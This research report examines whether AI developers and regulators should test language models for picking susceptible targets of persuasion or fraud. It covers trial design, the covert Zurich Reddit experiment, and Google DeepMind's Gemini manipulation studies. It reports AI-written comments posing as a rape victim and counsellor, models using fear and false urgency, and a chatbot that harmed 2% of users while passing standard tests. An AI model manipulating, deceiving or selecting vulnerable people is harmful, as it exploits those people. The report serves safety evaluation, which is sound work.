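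A model that refuses to rank people may still be able to do it. In the experiments of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-5.2 almost always refused to persuade people, so the results are little guide to how persuasive it could be. If a model refuses to rank some people and the researchers fill the gaps at random, its score will move closer to the lottery's. The researchers should report refusals separately and, if the developer agrees, also test a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse. In a trial with proper consent, the instructions can also truthfully say that the participants have agreed and that only a £1 bonus is at stake, which may be enough to avoid a refusal.

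Even a model that doesn't refuse the task can do badly if its instructions are poor. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. The researchers should try several sets of instructions on the earlier test group and choose one before the trial. They should put similar effort into the regression and the experts' rule, or the comparison will unfairly favor the model.

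### Selection and writing together

A two-by-two version of the trial varies who chooses the people and who writes the appeal. The table gives invented effects on the average gift, each measured against people from the same audience who saw no appeal.

| | Standard appeal | Model's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| People picked by lottery | 6 pence | 9 pence |
| People picked by the model | 10 pence | 15 pence |

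Selection alone adds 4 pence and better writing alone adds 3. If the gains simply added up, the model's appeal would raise gifts by 13 pence among the model's picks. The actual figure is 15, so the two compound:

compounding = (15 − 10) − (9 − 6) = 2 pence

Whether target selection and better writing compound depends on the scale. Here, selection raises the effect of either appeal by two-thirds, and better writing raises it by half in either audience, so there is no compounding in percentage terms. Money is the better scale for judging danger, because a fraudster who combined the two skills would gain more than the sum of the separate gains. The researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

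The model should write one appeal for everyone, because writing a separate appeal for each person would also test tailoring. Its list of people should stay the same for both appeals, since otherwise the audience would change along with the message. A real persuader would probably make a new list for each message, and the researchers could test that with an extra group.

Measuring compounding requires a large trial. With the same spread in gifts, the trial would need about 50,000 people who see an appeal, plus those who see none, to have an 80% chance of detecting a compounding effect of 2 pence.

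### The Zurich experiment

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran an experiment on ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling its users or moderators. They posted AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people.

*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' own summary, describes how they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of comment. For a generic comment, the model saw only the post. For a personalised comment, it also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. For the third kind, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had changed minds on the forum. For each post, the software produced 16 candidate comments and a language model picked the best.

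Post authors awarded a delta, the forum's mark of a changed mind, to 18.0% of the personalised comments, 16.8% of the generic ones and 9.0% of the third kind. The rate for human commenters was 2.7%. The personal data therefore added 1.2 percentage points over the generic comments. If the three groups were about equal in size, the true effect could plausibly range from a 7-point decrease to a 10-point increase.

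The researchers profiled people, but the profile affected only what the comment said, so they tested tailoring and not target selection. The comparison with humans is less reliable than the one between the three kinds of comment, because human commenters had chosen which posts to answer and the researchers dropped more than half of their 1,061 posts, which had since been deleted.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful.

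Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity or personal experience for the writer. They classed 46% as targeting an identity, but that figure includes comments that merely mentioned a group, such as teenagers or American tourists, so it overstates how often the comments used personal profiles.

The researchers also misled the model. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling instructions, which stated that the users "have provided informed consent" and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. Tests of whether a model complies with profiling requests should include a false claim of consent like this one, since a fraudster could easily make it.

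A university ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university holds the researchers responsible, saying that the lead researcher started the experiment only after leaving in September 2024.

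The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. The university at first argued that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish, so the full results of the experiment on the forum's users may never appear.

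The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers, especially those who approached them first. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on anyone. Such data can't replace a trial of target selection, because they include no control group. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but defend experiments that researchers conduct openly.

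### Safeguards that belong in the design

The Zurich committee could only advise, so a trial of target selection should require approval from a body that can stop it. For *RealityTest* (2026), a committee in a British government department reviewed research ethics and data protection together. A combined review would suit a trial whose main risk comes from personal data.

Participants would give away only part of a £1 bonus. After explaining the experiment, the researchers could let everyone take their gift back and still use the first decision as the result. The charity should be real. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind's researchers invented the charities and investment funds. This avoided real financial harm, but they had to stop participants from leaving the browser window to look the charities up. Refunding gifts to a real charity would avoid the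 same harm without the deception.

A harmless outcome limits what the trial can show. Someone who gives 50 pence after an appeal for children may be hard to defraud, so a model that picks donors well may not pick fraud victims well. The invented population can cover the dangerous cases, though less realistically.

Before they join, participants need to know that a model will read their information and predict how they will respond to a message. They should be able to consent separately to the use of their demographic facts, posts and chats. The researchers can hold back the subject of the appeal, much as in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), where participants read in the consent form that some details had been left out to keep the results valid. Knowing about the profiling may make people warier, but it affects both those who see the appeal and those who don't, so the comparison between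 them stays fair.

Chats and forum threads also contain information about friends, relatives and strangers who never agreed to take part. The researchers should use only the participant's own words and remove other people's names. They should also ask a forum's moderators before recruiting or posting there, as the Zurich committee now intends to require.

At the end, participants should learn what the appeal was for, how the selectors worked and why some people saw no appeal. Google DeepMind's researchers used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure people understood. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants could withdraw their data once they knew what the researchers had hidden. If people who were swayed by the appeal withdraw more often than others, the measured effect will be too small, so the researchers should report withdrawals for each group.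 They should tell participants their own rank only on request, and explain that it is a poor guide to any one person's susceptibility.

The rankings are the most dangerous thing the trial produces. A list of the 4,000 people most responsive to an appeal is much like what Epsilon's staff sold to fraudsters. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) discarded participants' identification codes once they had been paid. A trial of target selection should do the same and delete the profiles and rankings as soon as an independent analyst has checked the scores. *RealityTest* keeps its data for three years after publication, which would be too long for a record of who is easy to influence. Early deletion would mean that nobody could use the trial to test next year's model.

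The researchers also have to decide how much to publish. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* releases its data and code but only 24 example conversations. It withholds the rest partly because they often contain personal data, and partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their outcomes to train a more persuasive model. Someone could similarly use profiles labelled with people's responses to train a better selector.

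The researchers can safely publish the test's design, the baselines and the size of any gain over them. They can also publish the instructions they gave the model if it does no better than choosing by age. If it does much better, they should show the instructions only to other evaluators and the model's developer.

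## Should AI developers and regulators test for target selection?

In Google DeepMind's published studies of manipulation, the researchers choose whom the model tries to influence. Google and OpenAI both list manipulation as a risk, but neither definition mentions choosing whom to approach. The evidence so far supports adding a few checks of target selection that require little extra work to the tests developers already run, but it does not yet justify treating the skill as a severe risk in its own right.

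### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, with 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias, and exclude persuasion that uses evidence and sound reasons.

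Each experiment dealt with public policy, finance or health, and had four steps:

1. Participants marked a position on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy, how they would divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Two groups chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. For one of these groups, Gemini also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and for the other it had instructions not to deceive. The third group read cards that favoured one side.
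3. Everyone marked their position again.
4. Participants could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or by giving up part of a bonus to donate, invest or try a supplement.

| Subject | What changed more after a chat than after the cards | What the instruction to manipulate added |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Opinions and willingness to sign a petition | Nothing significant |
| Finance | Investment choices and willingness to stake a bonus on them | More people moved further in the direction they already leaned |
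| Health | Reversals of preference, but only with the instruction | More reversals |

The studies measure how often a model manipulates people separately from how well the manipulation works. Another language model measured the frequency by checking Gemini's replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Instructing Gemini to manipulate people made replies with these tactics more than three times as common, but in most comparisons the instruction made no significant difference to what people believed or did.

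Some tactics may have backfired. Participants changed their views less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

The cards also argued for a side, so the results measure only what a chat adds to one-sided reading, which is less than its full effect. The researchers suspect that the health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing. That could partly explain why Gemini did worst on health.

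Outcomes also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. These differences don't show that some populations are easier to influence, because the researchers compared how often people changed their minds or acted, without subtracting the results for the cards in the same country. People in one country may sign more petitions anyway.

The studies don't test target selection. The researchers recruited participants through crowd-working platforms and assigned them at random, so Gemini could not choose whom to approach. They left the study of personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable people for future work. According to King (2026) in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's next steps include testing how a model's ability to act as an agent contributes to manipulation. These tests could cover target selection, since an agent can decide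 whom to write to.

### What the developers' frameworks cover

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and if doing so would add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. The definition covers change "over the course of interactions with the model", so it applies to people who are already talking to the model, and skill at finding them would not count.

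Google calls the threshold exploratory and argues against very costly security for models that reach it, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold, and that it manipulated people more effectively than material made without generative AI but not significantly more effectively than earlier models.

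OpenAI tracked persuasion as a severe risk until April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it. The company said persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would instead rely on usage rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and on investigating misuse.

A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called OpenAI's decision a mistake, given the growing persuasive power of language models, and wondered whether the company was chasing revenue. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation defended the decision, saying that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than, say, help with a biological weapon.

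OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Manipulation is one of four systemic risks in the framework, with examples such as election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI assesses its models against tiers of capability for the other three risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control). It has no such tiers for manipulation, which it believes monitoring after release may address better than testing before release.

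In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework again. The changes it describes concern monitoring, alignment and security, and the announcement does not mention persuasion. A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated the company's new models under that framework for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and self-improvement.

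OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles requests to commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. This result concerns the model's propensity to assist with fraud and doesn't show how well it would pick victims for someone who got past its refusals. Anthropic published measurements of its models' persuasiveness in 2024, but these covered the messages the models wrote, not their ability to choose targets.

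### Would target selection meet OpenAI's criteria?

OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk are useful for deciding whether to test for target selection. The company has not published an assessment of target selection against them, so the right-hand column below is an inference from the evidence on fraud and persuasion.

| Criterion | Does target selection meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: frontier AI could lead to severe harm by an identifiable route | Partly. Epsilon's lists show the route from selection to fraud, but on a smaller scale |
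| Measurable | Probably, with finished trials |
| Severe | Doubtful |
| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful, unless AI brings it to new offenders or makes it far cheaper |
| Immediate or irremediable | Mostly not. Losses build up over time, and Epsilon's victims got some money back |

Severity is the hardest criterion to meet, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Epsilon client whose figures are known took about $109 from each victim. At that rate, even $100 billion in losses would require more than 900 million victims.

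The newer legal framework sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Reaching $1 billion would take about nine million victims losing $109 each, but only 50,000 losing $20,000 each, which is a realistic loss in a long romance or investment fraud. It is uncertain whether thousands of separate frauds run with the same model would count as one incident. Target selection seems a poor fit for OpenAI's list of extreme risks, but a reasonable part of any test for manipulation.

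### What the law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers effects as well as aims, so it could apply to a chatbot that learned to exploit certain users even if nobody intended it to. Being deep in debt probably counts as an economic situation, but it is less clear whether grief or loneliness would qualify.

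*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that this approach defines manipulation mainly by its harmful results. Google DeepMind's team used small stakes and measured results short of significant harm, mainly because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to test whether a model would. The team also counted manipulative tactics, because a developer can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release and the tactics might help predict harmful results. A regulator, however, can't tell from a system's conversations alone what vulnerable people would otherwise have done.

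The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that lists harmful manipulation among the risks developers of general-purpose models should assess. The code's description of that risk includes personalised targeting, which OpenAI's shorter definition leaves out. Developers who follow the code therefore already have some reason to look at selection, although "personalised targeting" could equally mean tailoring.

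Other EU laws limit the data that advertisers can use. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiles built from sensitive data, such as their health or political opinions, and from showing children any advertisements based on profiling. Separate rules require a person's explicit consent before anyone uses their data to target them with political advertisements online. These laws regulate the data a selection system uses, not how well it works, so a system that learned only from clicks might still find people in distress.

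An English case shows how data protection law can apply to a vulnerable target. In *RTM v Bonne Terre*, a recovering gambling addict sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of his data for personalised marketing. In January 2025 a High Court judge found that he had not validly consented, because his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. A higher court is free to reject this first-instance ruling. The judge decided the case on the issue of consent, so did not need to determine whether the company's data identified people who responded unusually strongly to its marketing, which is what a test of target selection would measure.

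### What existing tests would miss

OpenAI and its critics were arguing about persuasion in general, but the arguments below are about target selection. Those not attributed to anyone are inferences from the evidence, not positions anyone has taken in that dispute.

One reason for a separate test is that averages can hide harm to a few people. Williams and colleagues' chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in 2% of its users and still scored the same on standard tests as before its training. Google DeepMind's studies could also miss a group of that size. If the 10,101 participants were spread evenly, each topic had about 1,120 people in each of its three groups. If 20% of people donate after reading the cards, and Gemini does no better than the cards except with 2% of participants, all of whom donate, the share who donate would rise by 1.6 points to 21.6%. The 95% confidence interval for that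 increase would run from about −1.8 to 5 points, so the researchers would probably conclude that Gemini had no effect.

Developers should report existing results separately for groups such as older or anxious people. They could argue that this makes a new test unnecessary, but they would have to know which groups to look at, and a model trained with Williams and colleagues' method learned to target people by their favourite colour. A ranking test avoids this problem because the model proposes the group and the evaluator checks whether the message affected that group more. The argument for a test would be much stronger if reanalysis of large trials showed that effects were concentrated in a few people whom a model could identify in advance.

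Selection could also multiply the effect of persuasion. For example, if a developer flags models whose messages change the behaviour of at least 5 people in 100, a model that changes the behaviour of 4 in 100 would pass. But if that model can also find an audience in which the same messages work on 8 in 100, a fraudster who uses both skills would get twice the effect the developer measured.

The best objection to testing for target selection is that a fraudster could get the audience elsewhere, such as from a broker's list, and it would multiply the effect of the messages just as much. This is a good reason to set the threshold for concern low enough to allow for a well-chosen audience, whoever chooses it, but the model's own skill still matters because many fraudsters have no such list. A two-by-two trial of audiences and messages would measure how much the model's choices add.

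A developer might still skip the test if models that are better at reasoning or persuasion are also better at choosing targets, because an existing benchmark would then give enough warning. The little evidence available suggests that other scores may be poor substitutes. In Li and Ji's experiment, changes that made simulated answers more realistic often made the predicted effects of messages less accurate. Researchers could settle the question by having about 20 models rank the participants in the same finished trials by susceptibility, then comparing the results with the models' other scores. This would take computing time but no new participants.

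### Is there enough to gain from selection?

Coppock and colleagues concluded that the effectiveness of political advertisements does not vary greatly from person to person. A developer who thinks the same is true of influence in general could reasonably spend the money on other tests, since there would be little to gain from ranking people by susceptibility.

But people can differ more in how they respond to chatbot conversations than to those advertisements, and susceptibility to fraud varies far more, as Epsilon's repeat victims show. The advantage of selecting targets depends on how much of this variation a persuader can predict beforehand, which almost nobody has measured for conversations or for anything resembling fraud.

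Google DeepMind's experiments could provide a first estimate, because they include a comparison group and the researchers aim to release the data. In one subject, however, the fifth of people whom a model ranked highest would include about 225 in each group. The standard error of the effect among them would be about 4 percentage points, so researchers could detect only a large difference.

Measuring participants' trust in AI before the conversation would make future studies more useful for this purpose. The researchers asked about trust afterward, and the conversation may have changed the answers, so a model could not fairly use them to predict who would respond. Asking beforehand would take almost no extra effort, although the question might make some people warier of the chat.

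### Do fraudsters need a language model for this?

Data brokers already select targets, and ordinary statistical methods are enough to do it. Epsilon selected targets for fraudsters from 2008 to 2017, and Tappin and colleagues got the full benefit of matching advertisements to people using as little as one fact about each person. Under OpenAI's "net new" criterion, these existing methods count against a special test of target selection by AI.

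However, OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if existing tools could not achieve it at the same scale or cost, or for the same kind of offender. A lone fraudster has nothing like Epsilon's pooled records, but a language model that could rank strangers by susceptibility from their public posts, without records of anyone's past responses, would be a cheap substitute.

No published study appears to show that a language model can identify which people are most susceptible to influence. A model that did no better than choosing by age would add nothing to what a fraudster can do today, but one that did nearly as well as a conventional program trained on thousands of responses would be a real change.

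Cheap automation raises another doubt, since Herley's model implies that fraudsters have less need to select victims when software does the talking.

Approaching people takes labour, and each person approached may also report the fraud. Suppose one in 500 reports it, and the platform closes the fraudster's account at the first report. An account then reaches 500 people on average. If one person in 1,000 would pay, the fraudster gets one victim for every two accounts. If a filter raises that rate to one in 21, as in the earlier example, the fraudster gets about 24 victims per account, assuming that people who pass the filter are as likely to report the fraud as everyone else.

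Selecting targets could therefore become more valuable to fraudsters as platforms get better at catching them, even as conversation gets cheaper. Banks and platforms could find out which effect is larger by checking their own records for how many people a fraudulent account usually reaches before it closes, and why it closes.

### Would monitoring be enough?

OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release has some support. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a "pig butchering" scam, a fraud that builds up a victim's trust before taking their money. The scammers often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine. They approached these men by replying to their posts about golf, and used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages. A company that investigates misuse can therefore learn whom scammers are targeting, which no test before release would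 reveal.

Requests to select targets are harder to police than fraudulent messages. A false investment offer looks suspicious in itself, but a fraudster can send the same request as an ordinary marketer: a spreadsheet of customers and an instruction to pick the 500 most likely to respond. Developers also can't monitor models that people download and run on their own computers. For those models, a test before release is the developer's last chance to find out what the model can do before other people can use it.

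Target selection is easier to test before release than persuasion, which the anonymous researcher described as difficult to evaluate at that stage. Testing persuasion requires participants to talk to each new model, and Google DeepMind recruited thousands of people for this. To test selection, a developer can reuse a trial in which people have already responded to a fixed message and have the new model rank them by susceptibility.

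### Does the test create a tool?

A fraudster would want both the ranking that a good test produces and the instructions that got a model to make it. Even a published high score might encourage people to try using models to pick targets.

Developers can avoid most of the danger from rankings by using data from finished trials with the names removed, and by deleting the rankings after scoring. The instructions are harder to keep secret, because a short prompt is easy to reinvent. Withholding the test would therefore not keep the skill from a determined fraudster for long, but it would leave banks and regulators unaware of it.

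Testing models in new trials carries more risk than testing them on old data. If models' scores on finished trials and invented populations reliably predict how well they do in a new trial, developers will seldom need to run one. Nobody knows yet whether the scores predict this, and finding out would take at least a few carefully protected new trials.

### A cheap test first

These arguments favour starting with a small test. A developer could have each new frontier model rank the participants of several large finished trials by how susceptible they were to influence, and check whether it will also rank people for someone who plainly intends to cheat them. If the model ranks no better than simple rules, there is little reason to test it further, even though the test might miss a modest skill.

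If a model clearly does better, the developer should take this into account when judging whether the model has reached a threshold for manipulation, and should consider a new trial with consenting participants. The developer should also test the model with chat histories.

Regulators could provide trials whose results no model has been trained on, which developers can't easily do for themselves. A regulator or public institute could commission trials of harmless messages, keep the results sealed, and score the rankings that developers submit. Developers would never see who responded, so they could not train on the results, and the same test would apply to models from different companies.
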